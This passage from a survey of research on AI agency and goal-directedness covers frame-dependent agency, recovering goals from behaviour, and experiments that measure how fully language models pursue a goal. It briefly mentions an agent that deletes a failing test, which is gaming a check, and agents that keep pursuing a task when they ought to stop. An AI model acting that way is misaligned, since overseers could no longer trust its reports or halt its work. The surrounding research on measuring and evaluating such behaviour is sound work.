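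Requiring consciousness would also rule out some candidates. Beckmann and Butlin report Birch's view that if anything connected with a language model is conscious, it can only be a single pass through the network, which produces one token, or a physical implementation of the model. Someone who agreed with both Birch and Searle couldn't attribute a desire to a conversation, a character or a group. A single pass is too short to repair a program, and a server may be handling thousands of other people's requests at the same time. Someone with this view would probably have to say that when a model carefully debugs a program for hours, only the user wants the program to work.

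## Whether agency belongs to the system or to the description of it

Ana and Ben were talking to one subject if the subject is the model's weights, and to two if it is the conversation. Nothing about the model seems to force either choice. If every judgement about agency depends on a choice like this, a system may be an agent only under a particular description, not in itself. Davidson would have disagreed, because on his theory a belief and a desire cause the action regardless of who is observing. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) takes the opposite view, that describing something in terms of goals and beliefs is an optional perspective.

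Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, offer the most general argument for such dependence. They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and set four conditions for it, based on those of Barandiaran and colleagues. The system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its actions in pursuit of that goal. They argue that judging whether a system meets each condition requires a prior choice, and that the four choices together make up a *reference frame*.

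### The thermostat in different frames

The first choice is where to draw the boundary between the agent and its environment. The thermostat could be the box on the wall, the box and the heater, or both of them and the room. Abel and colleagues cite a similar example from Nan Jiang, in which a learning program processes its observations with a neural network. We could count the whole network as the agent, or only its last few layers, with the earlier ones as part of the environment. This choice can even affect which policy is best.

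A bird is the source of its wingbeats, but a wall hit by a wrecking ball isn't the source of its fall. Whether the thermostat is the source of its actions depends on which variables we include in the causal model. In a model with only a temperature, a switch and a heater, the thermostat starts the heating. If we add the person who set the dial, the thermostat looks more like an intermediate step between that person and the heating. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their causal test.

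Goals are too easy to attribute. We could say that even a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so, or that a rock has the goal of rolling downhill. To exclude these cases, we need a principle for deciding which goals to take seriously, and people can disagree about that principle.

A working thermostat turns the heater on at 18 degrees and off at 22. It adapts if any change of output in response to input counts as adaptation, but not if adapting means changing the rule itself, because it always does the same thing at 18 degrees.

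Abel and colleagues argue on philosophical grounds that any measurement of agency must be relative to a frame, and they call the choice of frame arbitrary. They say that they have not yet defined a frame mathematically or proved their claim formally, and that it is unclear how to choose a frame.

Some of this dependence is harmless. A suitcase weighs more full than empty, but that doesn't make weight relative, because the empty suitcase and the full one are different things. So are the box and the box with its heater. Abel and colleagues accept that the boundary might be a special case, but say that their argument doesn't rest on it alone. The disagreement about adaptation is also mostly about what the word means. Once two people have defined it, they can agree on everything the thermostat does. Goals are harder because two people could agree on what a goal is, watch the same system for years,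 and still be unable to tell which goal it has.

### Goals that fit the same behaviour

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, since no policy could do better than any other. McGregor and colleagues prove a similar result: if the observer may choose both a system's goal and its beliefs about the world, there is at least one choice, and usually many, that makes the system's behaviour optimal. For example, a clockwork mouse that always turns right can be interpreted as acting optimally if it wants cheese and is certain that the cheese is on the right.

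The zero reward is easy to dismiss. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, observe that attributing a constant utility to something never yields a false prediction, but never yields an informative one either. It is much harder to tell a system's goals from its mistakes, which is the subject of Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe an agent by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns the reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's skill and bias. The observer sees only the policy

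$$\pi = p(R)$$

and wants to recover $R$. Suppose a mouse always goes towards the cheese. The obvious explanation is that it wants cheese and plans well, but these also fit:

- It wants nothing, and its planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward.
- It is rewarded simply for doing whatever it does, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- It hates cheese, and its planner is so bad that it always does the opposite of what would serve it.

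When theories fit equally well, the usual choice is the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies the planner and the reward. Reversing the sign of both takes only a few extra symbols, so the cheese-hating mouse is about as simple as the cheese-loving one. The other two explanations add little to a bare description of the behaviour. Human biases need a long description. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore expect the sensible account of a person to be more complex than the silly ones.

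This last step is a conjecture, and the evidence given for it is weak. Human biases are complicated, so the sensible account is long, but it does not follow that any other way of generating the same behaviour is shorter. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might consist of goals and biases.

The problem with the sign is more serious, because you can't do the mouse a favour without knowing whether it loves cheese or hates it. The signs of electric charge, by contrast, are a convention, and physicists could swap them without losing anything. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what counts as roughly rational, which can't come from the observations alone. One such assumption might be that creatures get what they want more often than they would by chance. People routinely make assumptions like this about each other and mostly agree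 on them, but it is less clear which ones to make about a language model agent. If the agent deletes a failing test, it may have tried to repair the code and failed, or it may have succeeded in getting rid of the failure.

Experiments can resolve other ambiguities. If one of two foods is always closer to a mouse, the mouse's choices may not reveal which food it prefers. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) considers an experimenter who can change how the environment works at will. In one example, the experimenter learns that an agent will go to one place instead of another if the first is at most 4 steps away and the second at least 11, which reveals how much it values each. With this much control, halving the permitted error adds only a fixed number of experiments. Interventions can therefore rule out many goals that passive observation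 can't, but the method assumes that the agent acts optimally, so the experimenter must already know how competent the agent is.

### What behaviour reveals about new situations

An observer may want to know what a system will do next without caring about its true goal. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how far an observer can predict this from past behaviour. They make assumptions that favour prediction: the observer knows what the AI maximises, the AI always picks the option it expects to be best, and its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where it has been working.

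Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. There are five equally common kinds of patient, and two of the five have a certain level of blood pressure. A helps 40% of all patients and B helps 60%, so the AI chooses B. Now suppose doctors want to use the AI for patients on a second drug, which brings everyone to that level of blood pressure. The record isn't enough to predict which treatment the AI would choose for them, because two sets of beliefs fit the record exactly and lead to opposite choices. Among the patients who already had that level, B helped all of them and A helped half, which suggests that the AI would choose B again. But the drug changes the blood pressure of the other three kinds of patient, and the record doesn't show how the AI expects them to respond.

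| | Patients helped by A | Patients helped by B | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the original environment | 40% | 60% | B |
| With the drug, on one set of beliefs | 20% | 80% | B |
| With the drug, on the other set | 80% | 40% | A |

The record still tells us something. The AI could believe that B is better by as much as 80 percentage points or worse by as much as 40, but nothing outside that range. In a simple case like this one, an observer can rule out A if and only if

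$$P_B(z,\ \text{helped}) + P_A(z,\ \text{not helped}) > 1$$

where $z$ is the level of blood pressure that the drug produces, and each term is a share of all the patients who received that treatment. Here the sum is $0.4+0.2=0.6$. If nine in ten patients had already been at that level, with B helping all of them and A half, it would be $0.9+0.45=1.35$, and A would be out. Predictions are safer when the new situation was already common in the old environment. Watching the AI in several environments can also narrow the range.

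Some questions can't be answered from behaviour, however much data there is. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns that something about blood pressure will change, but not how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out either treatment. Behaviour also can't show whether the AI considers its own decisions fair, meaning that it expects a patient would have had the same result if they had belonged to a different group.

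Uncertainty about the goal makes prediction harder still. Suppose the AI maximises its own notion of health, and we know only that at least 90% of the patients whom a treatment helps are also healthy by that notion. The range then widens, from 82 points in B's favour to 64 against. If we don't know how the AI's notion of health relates to whether a treatment helps, the range runs from 100 points in B's favour to 100 against, and past behaviour doesn't narrow it.

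The AI may still have definite beliefs. Two sets of beliefs can fit the record even if only one of them guides the AI, and examining its internal workings might show which. Anyone who starts from the same record and assumptions will also calculate the same range.

### Mice, stones and black holes

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) draw the stronger conclusion that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. Much of their argument concerns problems with maximum entropy goal-directedness, the measure that MacDermott and colleagues proposed. Several of these problems involve variations on the example of the mouse looking for cheese.

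Rajcic and Søgaard consider a mouse in a maze with no cheese. Every strategy is equally good there, so a mouse that wanders at random looks just like one pursuing cheese. They take this to mean that the definition makes any agent goal-directed toward anything outside its influence. But the formal measure gives every mouse in this maze a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that zero is also the highest possible score there, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed. That is true but not a problem, since MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as a measure of evidence, and a maze without cheese provides no evidence about whether a mouse wants cheese.

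If a stone replaces the mouse, it can do only one thing, so its score can't be more than the logarithm of 1, which is zero. The score is also zero if the mouse ends up in a black hole whether it goes left or right, provided that the utility depends only on where the mouse ends up. Rajcic and Søgaard say that the verdict in this case depends on how one formalises the mouse's influence, but under that condition it doesn't. All policies earn the same utility, so the most random policy that earns this amount is to guess. The score is the improvement over guessing, which is $\ln 0.5-\ln 0.5=0$. The same calculation gives a score of zero for Ng and Russell's zero reward.

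Their objection about the grain of a goal is better. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any piece, or just to stop being hungry? Would it still go if it could eat the cheese only tomorrow? The formal measure doesn't resolve such questions, and MacDermott and colleagues admit that replacing a yes-or-no variable with a finer one can change the score. But we could easily test many of them by swapping the cheese for another piece, or delaying the meal, and seeing whether the mouse still goes. No series of experiments would settle every detail, but the same is true of people. Someone who wants a coffee may never have considered whether coffee ice cream would do, and there may be no answer, yet they definitely want coffee more than they want to be injured.

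In the last of these examples, two mice smell the same cheese and move at the same time. What is best for each depends on what the other will do, and if they are competing, one might walk away from the cheese as a bluff. The measure wasn't designed for this case, because it treats everything except one agent as an environment that doesn't reason about that agent. Methods from game theory can handle such cases, but the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical limitation, but it has little to do with whether agency is objective. Forecasting the weather also takes a lot of computation, even though the weather doesn't depend on the forecaster.

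Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would help. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained further classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance, and they conclude that networks don't encode goals directly. This is weak evidence, because raw weights are a poor place to look. In a typical network, one can reorder the internal units, which scrambles the list of weights, without changing what the network does. The Othello-GPT researchers instead probed the network's activity and checked the result by editing that activity. The evidence is also weak because sorting points into two groups is hardly a goal in the sense under debate.

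### From "relative" to "not objective"

Even if Abel and colleagues are right that agency is relative to a frame, that doesn't mean that nobody can measure it objectively. Velocity is also relative to a frame. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second on a train moving at 30 metres per second has a velocity of 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the track. Neither is the real velocity, but anyone can measure either and convert it into the other by adding or subtracting the train's velocity. The theory of frames for agency, however, has no general rule for converting a verdict in one frame into a verdict in another.

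Jørgensen and colleagues partly fill this gap by defining when a high-level description, such as "the country wants less pollution", is faithful to a low-level one that includes every citizen. Roughly, changing the citizens and then describing the outcome in terms of countries must give the same result as making the corresponding change to the countries directly.

They tried this in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country voted on how much to pollute. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent. They compared their errors with those of a baseline that always predicted the original levels. When each country used the median vote, treating countries as agents reduced the error by 88.6%. With the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which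 charges voters for the loss their vote causes others, it reduced the error by 95%. When a randomly chosen citizen decided, the predictions were 9.3% worse than the baseline.

The researchers described all the countries in the same way and changed only the voting rule. So how well the description worked depended on the countries, not just on the observer's choice of frame. This was a simple simulation, and another model of the random dictator might have worked better, but the example still shows that "relative" doesn't imply "not objective".

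Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that redescription has limits. They call something a *non-trivial* agent if it behaves rationally for some utility function and its policy changes when the rest of the system works differently. If each part of a system follows a fixed rule regardless of how the rest works, no faithful description that groups those parts together can turn them into a non-trivial agent, as long as it preserves all the distinctions between their inputs.

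Rajcic and Søgaard could answer that which frame "predicts better" depends on what someone wants to predict. That is true, but once someone has chosen what to predict, their interests don't affect which frame predicts it better. Rajcic and Søgaard's view is more plausible where two frames predict equally well but attribute different goals, as with Dennett's two observers of the same woman. How often this happens is an empirical question.

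### Which accounts survive

Frame-dependence poses little problem for accounts that already include a choice of variables or interpretation. Anyone using the causal test or maximum entropy goal-directedness can report the frame along with the result. The same is true of Biehl and Virgo's definition of an agent, which already includes an interpretation. The standard theory of action is compatible with a choice of boundary, but it requires there to be a fact about which desire caused the action.

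The view that agency belongs to the description conflicts most with the self-maintenance account, which holds that an agent draws its own boundary and generates its own norms. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) defends a related view, that we should explain how an action begins within a system instead of modelling the system from outside. Someone still has to decide which internal events count as the beginning. But a defender could reply that some frames are much better than others, and that any good model of a bacterium will include its membrane.

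If Rajcic and Søgaard were right that no objective measurement is possible, scores for goal-directedness would only describe how well a model fits a system, as they maintain. Dennett could still tolerate rival interpretations, but he would have to give up his claim that the success of the intentional stance is an objective matter. The self-maintenance account would be largely unaffected, because it doesn't infer an organism's norms from its behaviour. Searle's view would also stand, because he never thought that behaviour could settle what someone wants.

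A theorem could settle much of this question. It would need an exact definition of a frame, and it would show which verdicts hold in every frame that correctly predicts the effects of interventions. If the mouse were an agent that wants food in all of those frames, it would be unreasonable to say that its agency was only in the description. If there were always two such frames in which the mouse had different goals, and no intervention could distinguish them, its goal would belong to the description.

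Researchers could try an experimental version sooner, in which several teams study the same language model agent, each with its own choice of variables, and predict its behavior in altered environments that none of them has seen. If the teams with the best predictions had independently attributed the same goal to the agent, that would be good evidence that the goal belongs to the agent. If their predictions were equally good but they disagreed about the goal, that would support Rajcic and Søgaard.

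## Tests of how goal-directed language models are

It is hard to rule out rival explanations of what a mouse wants, partly because no one has given the mouse a goal. With a language model, an experimenter can state a goal in the prompt and measure how far the model's behaviour is organised around it. Counting successes isn't enough to measure this, because a model may fail either from lack of skill or from not using the skill it has.

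Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to measure unused skill. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal:

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_c}\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi'}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

Here $R$ is the result on the task, $\pi$ is the model's actual policy, $\pi_0$ is a random policy, and $\Pi_c$ is the set of policies available to something with the model's capabilities.

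Suppose a model has to build the highest tower it can from two of five blocks, which are 9.5, 8.8, 7, 6.5 and 5.7 cm high. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. The best tower is 18.3 cm, but the model measures imperfectly, so even at its most careful it would average 18 cm. If its towers actually average 17 cm, its score is $(17-15)/(18-15)=2/3$. A model that averaged 18 cm would score 1, even though it sometimes picked the wrong blocks. A score above 1 would mean that the researchers had underestimated the model's capabilities.

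This measure is quite different from maximum entropy goal-directedness, which MacDermott and colleagues based on prediction. The mouse that went towards the cheese 80% of the time got a low score on their measure. If that mouse has a poor sense of smell and 80% is the best it can do, it scores 1 on this measure, because $(0.8-0.5)/(0.8-0.5)=1$. A thermostat that keeps the room as close to 20 degrees as its sensor and heater allow also scores 1. The formula takes the goal as given and measures how fully the system pursues it, so a high score is not evidence of agency in any more demanding sense.

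### Building towers

Everitt and colleagues tested models in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model can measure a block as often as it likes, but the readings are noisy, with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, a single reading is typically off by about 0.8 cm, the average of four readings by 0.4 cm and the average of sixteen by 0.2 cm. There were four main tasks:

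- *Information gathering*: measure the blocks and build the highest possible tower from two of them.
- *Cognitive effort*: given the heights, work out how to divide all the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height.
- *Plan and execute*: work out the same division and build it, in a world that replaces a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes interrupts with a passage from Wikipedia.
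- *Combined*: do all of this without being told the heights.

To estimate how well a model could do, the researchers tested each skill separately. They tested measuring by asking the model to find the height of one block and recording its errors. A simulation then added a randomly chosen error from that record to the true height of each block in the tower task, and picked the two blocks with the greatest resulting heights. The average true height of these towers over 10,000 simulations is what the model should achieve if it measures as carefully during the tower task as it does when measuring is its only task. For the other tasks, the simulation also used records of how many arrangements the model could think of, and how well it could evaluate, choose and build them.

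The team ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most of the models did not use their full capabilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each, but it went ahead without doing so, and its towers were not the best possible.

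A model that takes few measurements may still be pursuing its goal. In another run, the same model measured two shorter-looking blocks once each and the two tallest-looking ones four times each, then built the highest tower possible with four blocks. The score handles this case correctly because it depends on the tower's height, not the number of measurements.

The results also showed that a more skilled model is not always more goal-directed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building towers to a given plan, but did no better than the other models when they also had to make the plan, so they got lower goal-directedness scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full capabilities.

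The length of the conversation can't fully explain why models do worse on the full task. Everitt and colleagues tested this by leading the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation, which made it at least as long as the full task. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, although length did seem to hurt Gemini 1.5 Flash.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. This order also partly matched their persistence in a separate test, in which a tower of 15 blocks fell and the model could rebuild it or give up. This is some evidence of a stable trait, but it comes from eight models in one toy world. Everitt and colleagues say that establishing such a trait would ideally take hundreds of tasks in tens of domains.

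The method depends heavily on the assumption that small tasks need less motivation than large ones. If a model is as careless when measuring a single block as it is on the full task, the researchers will underestimate its capabilities, and the model can get a full score for goal-directedness without ever making a full effort. The model must also understand how the subtasks fit together. The researchers had to nudge the models to consider that their first arrangement might not be the best.

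The test also covers only the goal in the prompt. A developer may have trained the model to keep its answers short, and taking one measurement per block could be an efficient way to pursue that goal. People make similar trade-offs when they put less than full effort into a task to save energy. The score would be equally low if the model had no strong goal at all.

A forum post about the work, *GDM paper*, complained that the test was already mostly too easy, so it couldn't show whether later models were more goal-directed. Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 scored above 95%, and even GPT-4 scored above 70%. The post also pointed out that the method works only for tasks that divide cleanly into subtasks whose results predict the result of the whole. Repairing a large program, the language model agent's job in the earlier examples, doesn't divide like that, because what the agent finds in one file determines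 what it needs to do in the next.

### Encouragement, effort settings and newer models

If goal-directedness is like motivation, encouragement might increase it. Everitt and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother". Both effects were clearest with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model did far worse than its measuring skills would have allowed.

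Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, tried ten such messages on five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Discouraging messages reliably reduced the length and quality of the models' work, while encouraging ones, such as a promise of $1,000, had mixed effects. The effect of the discouraging messages is hard to interpret, because a cooperative model that reads that there is "no point in trying hard" may do less because it takes this as a hint about what the user wants.

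The researchers also asked the models to rate their motivation for each task from 0 to 100. The ratings were consistent, predicted which of two tasks a model would choose, and correlated with the quality of the work as judged by a language model (0.33 to 0.41). But they didn't adjust for capability. One low-rated task was counting from one to a billion, which no model could finish in a single answer. Part of the correlation may therefore come from models giving low ratings to tasks they can't do well.

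Newer models have superseded all of these, and nobody seems to have repeated the block experiments on the models of 2026. Newer agents still sometimes act without gathering information they could easily get. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) reports tests of agents that answer questions about collections of data. With its reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 answered 24% of the questions in one set without using a tool to look at the data. At high reasoning effort, this fell to 3%, and accuracy rose from 37% to 70%. At low effort, GPT-5.5 answered 96% of the questions without looking at the data, and raising its effort changed this only a little.

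In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 55% of the episodes in the basic condition at low effort and all of them at high effort. Whenever it failed at low effort, it had quit before reaching the limit of 100 actions. The agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) explored too little in trial runs, so the study did not let them start writing their papers for the first 48 hours unless a second agent judged their exploration sufficient. They still committed to unpromising approaches too quickly.

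None of this work tested the necessary skills separately, so we can't calculate a capability-adjusted score from it. The score would also depend on which effort setting we use to measure capabilities. If we include what GPT-5.4 can do at high effort, it should get a low score with reasoning switched off, because it leaves most of those capabilities unused. If we count only what it can do with reasoning off, its score could be high. The second option seems better, because it would be strange to call the model unmotivated when a person chose the setting. But then two scores are comparable only if the researchers report the settings.

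A high score isn't always desirable either. *Just Do It!?* (2025) studies the opposite failure, *blind goal-directedness*, in which an agent that operates a computer keeps pursuing its task when it ought to stop or reconsider. A language model read each agent's reasoning and actions and judged whether the agent showed an intention to do this and, separately, whether it carried that intention out. An agent could have a perfect capability-adjusted score and do very badly on this test, because the formula rewards only success at the assigned task.

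### Reading a model's map

On the standard theory of action, an agent with a strong desire can still make a mistake because of a false belief. A mouse that wants cheese will go the wrong way if it is wrong about where the cheese is. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for such mistakes by comparing a model's moves with its internal picture of the world. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight model from OpenAI.

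The model was given a whole grid as text and had to reach a goal square by the shortest route, one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open rooms to mazes, and a standard search algorithm computed the best moves in each. The model's moves were optimal 97.3% of the time in the smallest grids and 78.7% in the largest. They were optimal 100% of the time in open rooms and 66.6% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests that the model was responding to the layout of the task and not to an irrelevant feature, such as the goal usually being on the right.

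Some grids also contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. In grids with two equally short routes, it took the one with the useless key 67.3% of the time. A model that ignored the key should have taken that route about half the time.

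Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned from games to associate keys with progress. Another possibility is that the prompt encouraged this behavior, because it included long instructions on collecting keys and opening doors and mentioned that a door might block the path. It would help to repeat the test with a prompt that doesn't mention keys, or with another object in the key's place. The 17% figure also needs a comparison with how often the model would cross that square if it were empty.

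The researchers trained probes on the model's internal activity just before it began to reason, to find out how it represented the grid. Given this activity and a square's coordinates, a probe had to classify the square, for example as wall, open space, goal or the model's own position. A small neural network classified about 70% of the squares correctly. In 11-by-11 grids, it reached 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a simpler linear probe. The resulting maps tended to mark several neighbouring squares as the goal, and they showed walls poorly.

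The gap between the two probes makes the map harder to interpret. A neural-network probe can do some computing of its own, so it may have assembled the map from information that the model never combines in that way. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it.

Arghal and colleagues then worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with what the model did.

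| Grid size | Moves that were right on the true grid | Moves that were right on the decoded map | Wrong moves that were right on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 by 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 by 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 by 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 by 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| Average | 86.9% | 82.5% | 57.9% |

On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

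I think this conclusion is too strong, because some wrong moves would fit any map by chance. Usually one or two of the four directions lie on a shortest route, so a random direction would be right on an unrelated map perhaps a quarter to a half of the time. The paper gives no such baseline for the 57.9%. The researchers could get one by comparing each wrong move with a map decoded from a different run.

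The model's moves also fitted the true grid better than the decoded map at every grid size. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, between 61% and 87% were right on the true grid, depending on grid size. If the decoded map showed what the model believed, it should explain the moves better than the true grid does. Probe error is a simpler explanation for many of the differences between the map and the grid.

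Arghal and colleagues reply that choosing only the most likely square for the goal and for the model's position discards the model's uncertainty. When they allowed up to ten candidate squares for each, the maps fitted more of the moves than the true grid did. But with enough candidates in different directions, almost any move will be right for one of them, so this result needs a baseline too.

Editing the activity is a better test of whether the model uses the map, as it was with Othello-GPT. Arghal and colleagues copied activity from a run in which the goal or the model's position was different, and checked whether the model now made the move that suited the other grid. It never did in 456 attempts at copying a single layer. It always did when they copied all the layers at once, but this replaces so much of the computation that the result is weak evidence about any particular map. The researchers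 suggest that the information could be spread over many layers, but the model could also be choosing its moves without using the decoded map.

They also looked for plans by training a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from its activity. After the model had reasoned, the decoder got the first move right 66% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Before the reasoning, it got the first five moves all right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. The 0.1% baseline is probably too low, since routes through a grid often continue in the same direction for several steps.

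All of these grids were fully visible. When the researchers hid the squares that the model hadn't yet come near, it ran into walls and went back to known dead ends. GPT-5.1, a much stronger model, also returned to dead ends. The researchers left partly hidden grids for later work because they couldn't tell whether the models lacked the ability or the goal.

### Knowing the right move and making another

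A follow-up by an overlapping team weakens the "wrong map" explanation further. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied 3,194 decisions by the same model in a grid with a key and a door. They estimated how likely the model thought each possible situation was, using probes, and how much it valued each situation, by working backwards from its choices. They then calculated how much value the model lost by its chosen action $a$, compared with the best action given its own beliefs:

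$$R=\max_{a'}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim \hat q}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim \hat q}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

Here $\hat q$ is the model's estimated belief about the current situation $s$, $T(s,a)$ is the situation that the action leads to, and $g$ is the estimated value of that situation to the model. Suppose that, under $\hat q$, moving right has an 80% chance of leading to a position worth 2 and a 20% chance of leading to one worth 0, while moving up always leads to a position worth 1. Moving right then has an expected value of 1.6, so a model that moves up has a gap of 0.6.

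The average gap was 0.47 when the researchers made the model answer immediately and 0.27 after it had reasoned. But the probes identified the model's position less accurately after reasoning, with the share of exact answers falling from 35% to 13%. Reasoning therefore seems to have improved the match between belief and action without improving the model's representation of the grid. In three failures that the paper describes, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and then chose that direction anyway, so a false belief about the wall can't explain those moves.

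The exact size of the gap is less reliable. The estimated values predicted 29% of the model's immediate choices in new situations, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing, and 45% of its choices after reasoning. If the estimated values are wrong, an action can look inconsistent with the model's preferences when it isn't. The gap could also have shrunk partly because the estimates fit the choices made after reasoning better.

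Okcu and colleagues also tested whether the written reasoning controls the action. When they inserted the reasoning from one decision into another and made the model choose, its choice followed the inserted text. Edits to its internal activity during reasoning had much less effect. The reasoning is therefore at least partly like the shopper's list rather than the detective's, because changing it changes what the model does. The comparison is incomplete, though, because the move that the model would make if interrupted typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. When the text stated a decision explicitly, the model's preference had nearly always settled already, typically about 500 tokens earlier.

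### Goal-directedness without a known goal

The tower and grid experiments all measure pursuit of a goal that the researchers chose. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) wanted a test that didn't require knowing the goal. Like Dennett, they count a system as goal-directed if attributing a goal to it describes its behaviour well. To exclude contrived goals, they favour *sparse* rewards, which only a few situations or actions earn. For example, they would favour rewarding a mouse for one piece of cheese over giving it a separate reward for every step.

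Their method is to generate many policies that do well on randomly chosen sparse rewards, and equally many that are simply random, and then train a classifier to tell them apart. If it gives a policy $\pi$ a probability $p$ of having come from the first group, the policy's goal-directedness is

$$G(\pi)=\frac{P(\pi\mid \text{sparse reward})}{P(\pi\mid \text{random})}=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

so a probability of 0.8 gives a score of 4.

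In artificial worlds with ten states and four actions, the classifier's most useful clue was how often a policy stayed in the same state. A random policy gets stuck in many states, whereas one that aims at a few rewards tends to keep moving until it reaches them. The classifier could detect that a policy was good at something, but it was much less successful at detecting a simple goal, which required telling policies for sparse rewards from policies for rewards scattered everywhere.

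Xu and Rivera then tried to extend this second, harder distinction to a language model. They trained versions of Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems, scoring either every token of the text or only one token chosen at random. A classifier could distinguish the versions by their internal activity, even after training on a different set of problems. It placed a version scored on ten tokens between the other two.

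This probably has little to do with goals. Both kinds of scoring are supervised learning, so neither version had to learn that a step is useful because of where it leads. A model that gets feedback on one token gets much less feedback in total, and the classifier may just have detected how much training had changed the model. Xu and Rivera call the evidence preliminary.

A more informative test would compare a model rewarded only at the end of long tasks with a second model trained to copy the first one's actions step by step. On Butlin's account, only the first would be an agent. If a classifier could tell two such models apart on tasks outside its training data, even when the models behaved identically, it would be detecting an internal difference. Researchers would still have to show that the difference lay in the models' goals. They could, for instance, edit the activity that the classifier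 relied on and check whether the first model stopped pursuing the reward.

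## Tests of which motive lies behind a model's behaviour

Even when a model pursues a goal very persistently, it can be unclear what the goal is. A language model agent that gets every test to pass could be aiming for a working program, a satisfied user or a high score. As long as the same actions achieve all three, its behaviour won't show which one it is aiming for. The easiest way to find out is to ask the model.

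### Asking models what they prefer

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between outcomes from a list of 500. These ranged from "You receive a pet parrot" to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The model had to reply with "A" or "B". Because a model's answers vary, the researchers asked about each pair repeatedly, in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

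They then looked for a utility function that would reproduce the choices. In their statistical model, each outcome has an average utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$, and the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$\Pr(x\text{ over }y)=\Phi(z),\qquad z=\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Suppose a kettle has an average utility of 0, a parrot 1 and a holiday 2, each with a variance of 0.5. The formula predicts that the model will choose the parrot over the kettle 84% of the time and the holiday over the kettle 98% of the time. If the model preferred the holiday to the parrot, the parrot to the kettle and the kettle to the holiday, no set of averages and variances would fit, so a good fit is evidence that the model ranks the options consistently.

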